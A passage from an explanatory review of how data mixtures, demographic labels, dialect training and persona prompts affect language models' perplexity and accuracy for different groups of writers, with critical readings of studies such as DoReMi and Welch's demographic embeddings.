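| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Compared with a model trained on the original mixture, the large model had lower perplexity on all 22 sources, including those whose share had fallen. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources both need few examples, which leaves more room for text that also improves performance on other sources. Reweighting therefore does not have to hurt the majority when the original mixture was poor.

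All eight sources that started with less than 1% of the tokens gained share, but part of that gain comes from the proxy's starting weights. The proxy begins with an equal weight of 4.5% for each source, and seven of the eight ended up below that. The gains may therefore be weaker evidence than they appear that reweighting would help a small dialect.

The weights also changed with the proxy's size. With a proxy of 1 billion parameters, DoReMi gave the largest increase to a different collection of web pages. That proxy, which was trained directly with group DRO, did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources, whereas the 280-million-parameter proxy had beaten its ordinary counterpart on 19. DRO may therefore not work as a direct training method for large language models, though Xie and colleagues suspect that the problem is multiplying losses by weights and that sampling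 the data by those weights would work better.

Later methods mostly look for good mixtures without DRO. Many train small models on a range of mixtures, fit a formula that predicts loss from the domain weights, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) treats the search for a good mixture as an experimental design problem. Other methods adjust the weights during training. GRAPE, for example, gives more weight to the domains where the model is improving most slowly, an idea similar to DRO.

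The newest work concentrates on reducing computation and improving general ability. Developers keep adding and revising datasets while they build a model, so *Olmix* (2026) recalculates the weights only for the domains that a revision affects. This took 74% less computation than recalculating all the weights each time, and the resulting model did 11.6% better on downstream tasks than one trained without choosing a mixture. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) looks for a balance between general language, mathematics and code.

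### Demographic groups as domains

No published study appears to have weighted a language model's pretraining data by the writer's demographic group. Chen and colleagues describe domains based mainly on data sources, and more recently on topics or skills. The developers of many leading models do not disclose their data mixtures, so some may weight by demographic group privately.

Xie and colleagues write that methods like theirs can reduce the disparity between majority and minority subgroups, but they measured only text sources. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), which also reweights domains by their loss, warns readers not to take its gains as evidence of greater fairness. A domain such as web pages contains text by many groups. Raising its weight increases a dialect's share of the training data if the dialect is more common there than elsewhere, but nobody chose the weights with that in mind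 or measured the effect.

Researchers have applied these methods to groups of speakers in systems other than language models. *Not Safe for All* (2026) uses group DRO to train safety filters for image generators, with 12 groups defined by a prompt's dialect and whether it is toxic. It also draws equally from every group in each training batch, so that smaller dialects are not underrepresented. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts group DRO to speech recognition, with languages as the groups. *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (2025) compares mixtures of recordings by average error and by the gap between speakers with and without a cleft. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies DRO to language models, but it groups sentences by whether they mention gender or religion rather than by who wrote them.

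A developer could extend DoReMi to dialects by using a classifier to group documents in a dialect, such as AAE, into their own domain. The choice of reference model would then be critical. For example, the lowest possible loss on AAE might be 3.0 nats per token, while the reference model scores 3.8 because it saw so little AAE. A proxy that also scores 3.8 would have an excess loss of zero, so DoReMi would lower the weight on AAE even though the proxy could still improve by 0.8 nats per token. To avoid this, the developer would need to train the reference model on much more AAE, which would take more AAE text than most web collections contain.

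## Giving the model the writer's age, gender, religion and location

A reweighted model still has to infer from the text who is writing, while conditioning gives the model that information directly. *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* is the most direct published test of how conditioning affects each group's perplexity. In it, Charles Welch and three colleagues gave a language model the age, gender, religion and location of Reddit users.

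### Finding the users' attributes

Reddit profiles have no fields for these attributes, so the researchers searched comments for users' statements about themselves. They took age from statements such as "I am 25 years old" and classed users as "young" or "old", split at 30. They took location from "I live in" and "I am from", and sorted the places into six regions. They took gender from self-descriptions such as "guy" or "woman", and religion from phrases such as "I am a Christian", counting atheists, agnostics and secular users as one group. They dropped users who named two religions or whose stated ages were too far apart for the period their comments covered.

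They then checked the labels by reading the matching comments of 100 users. Their reading agreed with the automatic label 96% of the time for age, 94% for gender and location, and 78% for religion. These percentages leave out users with no label. Only 17% of users had a known location, so a random sample of 100 would have included about 17 locations to check.

The search for religion matched phrases anywhere in a comment, so it would have counted "people assume I am a Muslim" as a statement of the writer's religion. Such errors distort small groups most, because a few mislabelled writers can make up a large share of a group with few real members.

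The larger sample has 61,627 users with at least two known attributes, and the smaller has 354 with all four. Where the attributes are known, most users are young, male and American, and atheists are the largest religious group. The researchers did not look for race or dialect, so the results are not direct evidence about AAE.

### A vector or a matrix for each group

A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The researchers trained a simple network on about 1.4 billion tokens of Reddit text to predict the words around each word, which produced an embedding of 100 numbers for each word. They tried two ways of adding the writer's attributes.

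The simpler design has one vector, also of 100 numbers, for each attribute value. There are 19 values, including "unknown" for each attribute. During training, the network adds up

word + age + gender + religion + location

where each term is a vector. A writer's attributes therefore shift every word in the same direction, whether the word is "health" or "the". All 19 vectors together contain only 1,900 numbers.

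The other design has a separate matrix for each attribute value, and each matrix has a vector for each of about 503,000 words. "Health", for example, has one vector for young writers and another for old ones. The network learns these matrices alongside a generic one, so it can use everyone's text to train the generic matrix while the others capture how each group's usage differs. The 19 matrices contain about 956 million numbers.

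The matrices pick up differences between groups. The words closest to "health" include "care", "reform" and "insurance" for older users, and the video game terms "regen" and "mana" for younger users. The words closest to "blush" include "smile" and "chuckle" for men, and "bronzer" and "lipstick" for women.

The researchers gave these embeddings to a language model that they trained on 50,000 posts by 34,110 users in the larger sample. In the full version with matrices, the model receives five vectors for each word, one generic and one for each of the writer's four attributes.

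### Overall perplexity

| Information given to the model | Numbers per word | Perplexity, larger sample | Perplexity, smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic embeddings | 100 | 116.0 | 112.1 |
| Larger generic embeddings | 500 | 115.8 | 112.6 |
| Attribute vectors | 200 | 116.7 | 113.0 |
| Age matrices | 200 | 109.4 | 110.3 |
| Gender matrices | 200 | 109.4 | 109.9 |
| Location matrices | 200 | 109.7 | 112.9 |
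| Religion matrices | 200 | 110.9 | 112.0 |
| All four sets of matrices | 500 | 107.7 | 109.1 |

Attribute vectors did not help. The researchers suspect that differences between groups are too fine-grained for a single vector to capture. Using all the matrices lowered perplexity by 7%, from 115.8 to 107.7, a statistically significant improvement. The larger number of parameters does not explain this improvement, since generic embeddings of the same size barely outperformed small ones.

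The 7% is probably too high, because the generic model's overall perplexity of 115.8 is inconsistent with the paper's results by age. Every user is young, old or of unknown age, and the generic model's perplexities for these groups are 107.1, 115.1 and 112.3, so the overall figure cannot exceed 115.1. Weighting the three by their share of users gives about 111.4, and the same calculation for the model with matrices gives 107.7, exactly as reported. The results by gender and location also put the generic model between 111 and 112, as does its score of 111.7 on a separate set of posts used for tuning. The true improvement is therefore more likely 3% to 4%, close to the 3.1% in the smaller sample.

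Some of that may have nothing to do with groups, because a model can benefit from several separately trained embeddings of the same word even if they all describe general usage. Comparing against one larger embedding does not control for this. The location results suggest this happened here. Location matrices lowered perplexity in the larger sample, where 83% of users had no known location, but did not help in the smaller sample, where every user's location was known.

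A better control would assign users to made-up groups at random and learn matrices for those groups. King and Cook used a comparable control in their experiment with bloggers when they also adapted the model with text from randomly chosen people.

The Reddit researchers used a stricter control in a second test, which involved no language model. Crowd workers had written the first word that came to mind in response to each prompt. With several generic embeddings joined together, the ten words closest to a prompt included 32.4% of people's answers. Replacing two of these embeddings with ones for the person's age and gender raised the figure to 34.2%, and adding location lowered it to 32.9%. Age and gender therefore seem to carry some information about how people use words, but the benefit is small.

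### Results by group

Welch's 2021 dissertation, *Leveraging Longitudinal Data for Personalized Prediction and Word Representations*, includes the same experiment and gives each group's share of the users. The table lists these shares with the perplexities, first without group information and then with all four sets of matrices.

| Group | Share of larger sample | Perplexity, larger sample | Users in smaller sample (approximate) | Perplexity, smaller sample |
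|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 27.7% | 107.1 → 103.6 | 277 | 110.6 → 108.0 |
| Old | 18.9% | 115.1 → 111.1 | 77 | 114.0 → 112.0 |
| Male | 72.1% | 113.5 → 109.2 | 274 | 115.2 → 112.6 |
| Female | 18.4% | 100.9 → 97.8 | 80 | 102.7 → 100.4 |
| Atheist | 32.8% | 106.4 → 103.2 | 178 | 112.7 → 109.9 |
| Christian | 24.8% | 116.5 → 111.9 | 126 | 108.5 → 105.9 |
| Muslim | 5.5% | 112.7 → 108.5 | 33 | 109.5 → 108.4 |
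| Buddhist | 2.2% | 114.1 → 111.7 | 11 | 116.4 → 114.1 |
| Hindu | 0.8% | 122.4 → 115.6 | 6 | 158.1 → 159.5 |
| USA | 9.9% | 108.5 → 105.7 | 226 | 108.1 → 105.1 |
| Canada | 1.9% | 135.7 → 132.6 | 45 | 110.0 → 107.6 |
| Europe | 1.8% | 130.0 → 128.2 | 31 | 133.0 → 130.1 |
| UK | 1.2% | 115.3 → 113.5 | 21 | 96.9 → 96.9 |
| Asia | 0.9% | 109.3 → 108.6 | 14 | 145.3 → 145.4 |
| Oceania | 0.9% | 111.0 → 108.7 | 10 | 114.8 → 112.8 |

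*Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings* concludes that demographic information can improve performance "for all groups compared to simply training on all data". This is true of every group in the larger sample. In the smaller sample, perplexity rose for Hindu users and, very slightly, for users in Asia. It did not change for users in the UK.

The results for Hindu users in the smaller sample therefore do not meet the standard Suriyakumar and colleagues proposed for group labels. Nobody tested whether any group would have done better with another group's matrices.

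The exceptions are weak evidence of harm, because they come from about six, 14 and 21 people. The evidence that small groups benefited is not much stronger. Hindu users had the largest percentage improvement of any known group in the larger sample, but they probably wrote only about 40 or 80 of the test posts, depending on whether the test set had 5,000 or 10,000 posts (the paper gives both figures). The significance test covers only the overall result.

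Groups with fewer users did not always have higher perplexity. Women make up 18% of the larger sample and men 72%, but the model predicted women's posts better in both samples. HELM had found a slight difference in the opposite direction in its collection of regional Englishes. In the larger sample, perplexity was lower for Muslims than for Christians, although there were more than four times as many Christians.

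Differences in subject matter could produce either result, and for the smallest groups, so could chance. Without group information, perplexity for Canadians was 135.7 in the larger sample and 110.0 in the smaller one, while for users in Asia it was 109.3 in the larger sample and 145.3 in the smaller one. A group's English cannot plausibly differ that much between two samples from the same website. In groups this small, a few users with unusual interests or habits can determine the result.

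Giving the model the writer's demographic information did little to close the gaps between groups. The difference in loss between men and women fell from 0.118 to 0.110 nats per token. The difference between Canadians and Americans grew slightly, from 0.224 to 0.227.

Smaller groups also did not consistently gain more, unlike group B in the "soda" example. Perplexity fell by 3.8% for men and 3.1% for women. It fell by 5.6% for Hindu users but by 0.6% for users in Asia, although the two groups were almost equal in size.

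### Users whose attributes are unknown

The matrices also lowered perplexity for users with an unknown attribute, from 112.3 to 108.6 for unknown age and from 122.3 to 118.5 for unknown gender. The researchers point out that "unknown" includes people who stated the attribute in words that the search missed, people who belong to a group that the categories leave out, such as non-binary people, and people who never mentioned it. Choosing not to mention one's religion while revealing other personal details could itself be related to how a person writes.

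That may be true of religion, but it is a less convincing explanation for location. Users with an unknown location gained 3.5%, more than users from any of the six regions. They make up 83% of users, so their matrix is close to another general-purpose embedding trained on a lot of text. The regional matrices were trained on much less text, which could explain why they helped less.

The paper reports its largest improvement for users of unknown religion, from 122.3 to 109.1, but the 122.3 is doubtful. With that figure, the generic model's results by religion would average about 115, compared with 111 to 112 for the other three attributes. A figure of about 112 would make all four averages agree, and the improvement would then be about 3%, like most of the others.

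Unknown attributes would also be a problem for a real product, because many users would prefer not to give a predictive keyboard their religion or age. A developer could try to infer the attributes, but the researchers warn that this risks assigning people to the wrong group.

### What the experiment leaves untested

Every language model was trained on the same pooled posts, and only the information that came with the words differed. No model was trained on one group's posts alone, so the experiment shows that group information helps but does not show that pooling hurts. The phrase "simply training on all data" describes the generic model, but the model with matrices was also trained on all the data.

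The two quantities can differ widely, as they do for the Hindu users, who would have written about 400 of the 50,000 training posts. A language model trained on those 400 posts alone would almost certainly have predicted other Hindu users' posts far worse than the pooled model did. Pooling therefore helped them a lot, even if group information could have lowered their perplexity further.

The researchers also kept the mixture of users fixed, so the experiment does not show how much a group's share affects its perplexity.

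### Group matrices and personal matrices

The researchers also compared demographic matrices with personal ones, which they learned for each of 100 users who had written an average of 3.2 million tokens. Perplexity was 63.94 with generic embeddings, 61.80 with demographic matrices and 61.69 with personal matrices. All three are lower than in the main experiment because the researchers replaced more of the rare words with a placeholder, which is easier to predict. Learning a single vector for each user instead of a matrix made the model worse, with a perplexity of 68.98.

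These figures suggest that knowing four attributes of a writer helps the model nearly as much as training on millions of words of that person's own writing, though the comparison favours the groups because each demographic matrix was trained on more text than any user's matrix. The paper also does not report how many of the 100 users had known attributes. If few did, the demographic result depends mostly on the matrices for "unknown".

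*Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings* (Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2020) studied personal matrices for 100 users in more detail. The matrices lowered perplexity from 65.53 to 62.43, but doubling the size of the generic embeddings lowered it to 64.21 without any personal information. Over 40% of the apparent benefit of personalisation therefore came from the larger input.

The remaining benefit may come largely from what people write about. Personal matrices reduced perplexity relative to the original generic model by 5.5% on nouns and 5.0% on verbs, but by 1% or less on prepositions and on determiners such as "the". Welch and colleagues accept that the matrices may capture both topic and style.

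The same probably applies to demographic matrices, since the words near "health" and "blush" suggest gaming and make-up more than any dialect. If so, the label "female" helps partly by making a post about make-up more likely, and it may not help with a woman who never writes about make-up. The name of the subreddit, the forum where a post appears, would indicate its topic much better, but neither study gave this to the model. Welch suggests testing personal embeddings on subreddits absent from the training data, which would help to separate style from topic.

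A small sample of someone's writing may also be more useful than their demographics. In another of Welch's experiments, further training on only 2,000 tokens from a new user lowered average perplexity from 67.6 to 64.3 (4.9%). Combining that user's model with the models of people who wrote similarly, which doesn't require knowing anyone's age or religion, lowered it by about 2.4 points more than further training alone. The users and the training data differed from those in the demographic experiment, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

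### A small recurrent model

The Reddit experiment used an AWD-LSTM language model, a type of recurrent network that reads one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. A transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, can refer back to each earlier word directly, which makes it easier to infer things about the writer from the text. Better models than the AWD-LSTM were already available in 2020. In Welch's dissertation, the best version of the AWD-LSTM had a perplexity of 36.7 per word piece on a collection of news text (lower is better), while a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters reached 33.7 without any training on that collection.

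Other features of the experiment make a label more useful than it might be elsewhere. Reddit posts are short, with an average of 29 tokens among the 100 users with personal matrices, so the model sees little of a person's writing before making predictions. The model was also trained on only 50,000 posts. The matrices contain details of each group's usage that it had too little data to learn, so it may gain more from them than the mutual information. Welch left the use of these embeddings with transformers to future work.

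## Does group information still help large pretrained models?

A group label helps a model less if the model can already recognise the group from the text. Today's transformers are better at this than the small recurrent model in the 2020 Reddit experiment, so information about age, gender, religion and location may help them less than it helped that model. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment's perplexity comparison on a large transformer. In related experiments, researchers have given models a writer's earlier posts, trained them to predict group labels as an extra task, trained them further on dialects, or described a group in the prompt.

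How much a model can infer about a writer from text depends on the attribute. *SocioProbe* (2022) found that pretrained models learned about age and gender much more slowly than about syntax, and that this knowledge kept improving as the training data grew. Dialect is easier to detect, as Yang's classifier showed for AAE. A label is therefore more likely to add information about a writer's age than about a dialect that is visible in the text.

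### Group attributes and a writer's earlier posts

*Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained with group attributes, a person's earlier posts, or both. HaRT, the model that uses earlier posts, is a modified 12-layer GPT-2. It reads a person's posts in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block, it updates a vector that summarises what the person has written so far and uses it to predict the next block.

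The combined model, GRIT, works the same way but is also trained to predict the writer's age from the average of these vectors. Another version predicts openness, a personality trait.

| Model | Information about the writer | Perplexity on held-out posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 114.8 |
| GPT-2 adapted to social media | None | 36.4 |
| HaRT | Earlier posts | 28.2 |
| GRIT (openness) | Earlier posts, with openness as a training task | 30.3 |
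| GRIT (age) | Earlier posts, with age as a training task | 31.8 |

Earlier posts lowered the loss by 0.25 nats per token compared with the adapted GPT-2. Some of that gain may come from topic, as with the personal matrices. Adding the group task raised the loss by 0.12 nats for age and 0.07 for openness, perhaps because the second task used up some of the vector's capacity. (One sentence in the paper describes GRIT's perplexity as slightly lower than HaRT's, but GRIT's reported figures are higher.)

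GRIT learns to guess the writer's age from the posts and never receives it as an input, so this is not a direct test of group labels. The models that use only group attributes are versions of BERT, a masked-word model, so Soni and colleagues could not compare these models' perplexity with that of the others. They also did not report perplexity by group.

On classification tasks, adding the group attribute again gave no improvement over using earlier posts alone. In detecting a person's stance on issues such as abortion, the adapted GPT-2 scored 68.6 out of 100, HaRT 71.1 and the two versions of GRIT 70.8 and 70.1. Even HaRT's advantage over GPT-2 was not statistically significant. GRIT was better at estimating people's age and openness, as expected, since it was trained to do so. Its age estimates correlated with the true values at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for HaRT.

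### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Before pretrained transformers, *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (Hovy, 2015) found that information about age or gender consistently improved text classification in five languages. *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this was still true of BERT. It used reviews from the consumer website Trustpilot, written in five countries by people whose gender or age group was known.

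They started with a multilingual BERT and continued its training in two ways. One version learned only to fill in masked words in the reviews. The other also learned to predict the author's gender or age group (under 35 or over 45). They then fine-tuned both versions to classify reviews by sentiment or topic. The difference in performance between the two versions measures the effect of the group labels.

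Training on the reviews without labels raised the average sentiment score from 67.0 to 68.0, and training with gender labels raised it to 68.6. This is weak support for the older finding, since most of the gain came without labels. The extra training could also have helped by improving multilingual BERT's command of particular languages, since the model covers 104 of them. Hung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with BERT models that each covered a single language.

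| Starting model | Group label | Task | Gain from training on reviews | Further change from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Gender | Sentiment | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Multilingual | Gender | Topic | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Multilingual | Age | Sentiment | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Multilingual | Age | Topic | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Single-language | Gender | Sentiment | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Single-language | Gender | Topic | +0.2 | +0.2 |
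| Single-language | Age | Sentiment | +1.7 | −1.1 |
| Single-language | Age | Topic | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The table covers the version that predicted the author's group from each masked word. With single-language models, the gains from gender labels were not statistically significant, and age labels made the results worse. Most of the 1.1-point drop in sentiment scores comes from Germany, where age labels lowered the score by 4.1 points.

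The type of text mattered too. When the researchers continued training on social media posts or blogs instead of reviews, scores on American and British reviews fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points on average, with or without labels.

Hung and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from demographic knowledge. That is a little stronger than their regression analysis supports, since it still found a small benefit from gender labels. The models also did not receive the author's group as input when they classified a review. The experiment therefore shows that the models learned little of use from predicting the group, but not whether receiving it as input would help.

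*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) describes a design that directly supplies demographic information about the people who label comments as hate speech. It first trains a classifier on the text alone, then freezes it and trains an add-on that corrects its predictions using the labellers' demographics. Training gives extra weight to comments on which the first classifier is uncertain, where demographic information can help most.

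### Continued training for dialects

Developers can also continue a model's pretraining on text closer to a group's own. Such text is scarce for many dialects, so Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, tested whether more training on standard text could help instead. They trained Llama-2-7B for another 2,500 steps, or at most 82 million tokens, on German, Italian and Arabic web pages not selected for dialect. One version used the pages unchanged, and another used pages with random spelling noise, in which some words had a letter added, removed, replaced or swapped with its neighbour.

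The table gives bits per character, which is like bits per byte but divides by the number of characters.

| Test text | Before | After unchanged text | After spelling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| German dialects | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Standard Italian | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Neapolitan | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Arabic dialects | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

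Predictions improved on every variety, including the standard ones, but the gaps hardly changed. The German gap was 1.5 bits before training and 1.4 or 1.5 afterwards. Two other methods, which altered how the text was split into tokens or replaced tokens at random, did not improve predictions of German or Italian.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of standard text and tested them on dialect. One task was to recognise what a speaker wanted from a digital assistant. For German dialect speakers, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.4% after the model was trained on unchanged text, and to 71.2% after it was trained on text with spelling noise. For standard German, it rose from 94.2% to 95.5% with either kind of training. Across all tasks and methods, scores rose by an average of 3.0 points for dialects and 0.8 for standard varieties.

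Some scores on the standard varieties fell. In standard German, every method lowered the score for picking out details of a command, such as a time or place, from 30.8 to between 28.2 and 28.7. In a smaller test with another model, Qwen2-7B, training on unchanged text lowered the score for recognising names from 81.5 to 74.1 in standard Arabic and from 66.4 to 53.6 in Egyptian Arabic. Training on text with spelling noise left both scores almost unchanged. Each Qwen result comes from a single training run, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

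Better task performance did not require better prediction of dialect text. With spelling noise, task gains had a correlation of only 0.01 with the improvement in bits per character, but 0.81 with the increase in similarity between the model's representations of matching standard and dialect sentences. Srivastava and Chiang did not test English dialects, and random misspellings are unlikely to teach a model the grammar of AAE, such as the meaning of "she be studying".

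### Describing a group in the prompt

Describing a group in the prompt requires no training, but earlier studies disagreed about whether it works, as Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2024) note in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested it on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were. Some prompts described the person whose ratings the model should imitate, using one or two of gender, age, race and education.

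The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that people in that group had given. This measures agreement with people's judgements, not perplexity, so a model could get better at predicting Black writers' text while getting worse at imitating Black annotators' ratings.

The agreement score is 1 when the two distributions are identical. It falls by 0.25 if all the probability moves one step further from the human ratings. Without any description, instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, scored 0.047 higher on average for White annotators than for Black annotators.

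Adding a description improved agreement for 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect on the instruction-tuned models was near zero, but it differed between groups. Descriptions moved these models closer to the ratings of White people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, and further from those of Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. The largest fall in agreement for any single attribute was 0.033, for Black annotators.

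Most of the harm was on offensiveness. The first two columns of figures use a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (very offensive).

| Group in the prompt | Group's real difference from the average rating | Shift in the models' ratings | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |

Agreement fell by 0.087 for Black women. It fell less for Black annotators on intimacy ratings (0.018), and politeness ratings showed no harm to any minority group.

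Occhipinti and colleagues interpret these shifts as stereotypes about who takes offence. Comparing the first two columns is a fair test only if the model's ratings start at the human average, because ratings that start too high should come down. But the result for women is hard to explain without a stereotype, since women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's and the prompt still raised the models' ratings.

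The politeness results show that agreement can also improve for the wrong reason. The models initially rated emails as less polite than people did, so raising the ratings tended to improve agreement with whichever group the prompt named. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but naming them in the prompt raised the models' ratings.

### Stereotypes, wrong labels and privacy

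One reply to the charge of stereotyping is that a model can learn about a group from text its members wrote, instead of from the group's reputation. Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea (2022) found some support for this in *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*. They continued training BERT on blogs by women or by men, then measured how strongly it associated men with careers and women with family. The association score fell from 0.29 to 0.26 after training on women's blogs and rose to 0.52 after training on men's.

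Other sources gave different results. Reddit comments by women raised the score slightly, to 0.32. On a test of racial bias, web pages from African countries lowered the score from 0.23 to 0.14, but Reddit comments by users in Africa raised it to 0.36. Text by a group's members therefore does not reliably reduce stereotypes.

A model can also contain stereotypes that don't show in its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that stating a user's race or gender can change a model's internal estimates even when its output hardly changes. Testing only the output may miss these associations, which could affect the model in other tasks.

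Wrong labels are a separate problem, and they can hurt the majority more than the minority. Suppose the model in the original "soda" example relies completely on group labels. Group B, with 10% of the text, does better than it would without labels until more than 70% of its labels are wrong. Group A does worse once more than 1.4% of its labels are wrong, because the pooled model already predicted its writing almost as well as possible. Training on labels with a realistic error rate would reduce the damage by teaching the model to rely on them less. A model that also uses the preceding text can recover from a wrong label as it processes more of the text.

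Privacy is harder to protect if the model infers a person's group. Soni and colleagues warn that others could use models like theirs to target people without their knowledge or consent, and they released only their code and the less sensitive data. Replacing demographic labels with a person's earlier posts does not avoid the problem, since those posts can reveal age, personality and much else. Asking people for their group at least lets them refuse. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that developers who need group data only to check for unequal performance should tell people so and not use the data in the model's predictions.

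### Groups that do worse with their own label

People have good reason to withhold or misstate their group if the label makes a model less accurate for them. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an example with 101 people, in which all the young men and old women have a condition and none of the young women or old men do. A simple model that adds one amount of risk for being young and another for being female makes 24 errors, compared with 50 for a model without these labels. But all 24 errors are on young women, for whom the model without labels made none.

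The same thing happened with real patients when Suriyakumar and colleagues trained simple models with group labels on six clinical datasets. In four of them, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate than it would have had without labels or with another group's label. In a further test on patients with kidney injury, adding sex and race lowered the overall error in predicting deaths by 1.4 percentage points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men.

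A developer can remove this harm by using the labels only for groups that benefit, or can train a separate model for each group on that group's data alone. For Black women with kidney injury, a separate model lowered the error by roughly 30 percentage points, which suggests that pooling the groups' data had substantially increased their error. However, the test set had only about 410 patients across six groups, and in another dataset a separate model raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about ten points.

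Large language models can learn combinations of attributes that these simple models cannot, so they should be less prone to the first kind of error. Their developers may still choose the version with the best average result, which can be worse for some groups. Checking whether each group benefits takes a lot of data when the benefits are small. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a bound under which confirming a benefit half as large takes about four times as many people.

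### Keeping answers the same for everyone

Some researchers try to stop group information from affecting answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told three open models that the user was, for example, a teenager, a Muslim or unemployed, then asked questions whose answers did not depend on the user's identity. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by up to 3.8 percentage points across 18 identities. The model's internal representations distinguished true from false answers about equally well for all 18, so it seemed to have the same knowledge for every user but did not always use it.

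Their remedy uses a program to find statements of identity in the user's message and a language model to judge whether each one affects what the answer should contain. The system removes the irrelevant ones and answers the edited question. It can then adapt the answer's style to the user, for instance by using simpler sentences for a high-school student, and check that the meaning has not changed.

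On four tests, the first two stages reduced the average difference between identities by 57% to 89%. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the model's accuracy when users stated no identity. Instructing the models to ignore identity was less reliable, and it increased the differences by 32% on a test of refusing harmful requests. Most of the original differences were small, with identities typically less than one percentage point from the average.

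Zhang and colleagues remove only explicit statements of identity. Their method would leave a message's AAE unchanged, so a model that answers dialect speakers less accurately would continue to do so. The method can also delete relevant information, as when it removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

### Predicting a writer and answering a reader

A chatbot can use group information to predict what users write and still give them all equally accurate answers. Knowing that a user speaks AAE could help it interpret "she be studying" as a statement about a habit, but is no reason to change the facts in its reply.

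Predicting a group's text more accurately can even make a model's answers worse. Suppose 60% of a group's members answer a factual question correctly. The model that best predicts their answers gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.67 nats. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has a higher loss on the same answers, 1.85 nats, but is a better source of information. An assistant that imitated the group to lower its perplexity would repeat the group's mistakes.

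For a predictive keyboard, the correct output is the user's own next word, so lower perplexity on a group's text directly benefits its members. Lower perplexity is useful in a chatbot mainly because it helps the chatbot understand the group's members. Group information should change the content of a chatbot's answer only when the correct answer depends on it, as when a user asks which medical screening is recommended at a certain age or which laws apply in a certain place.
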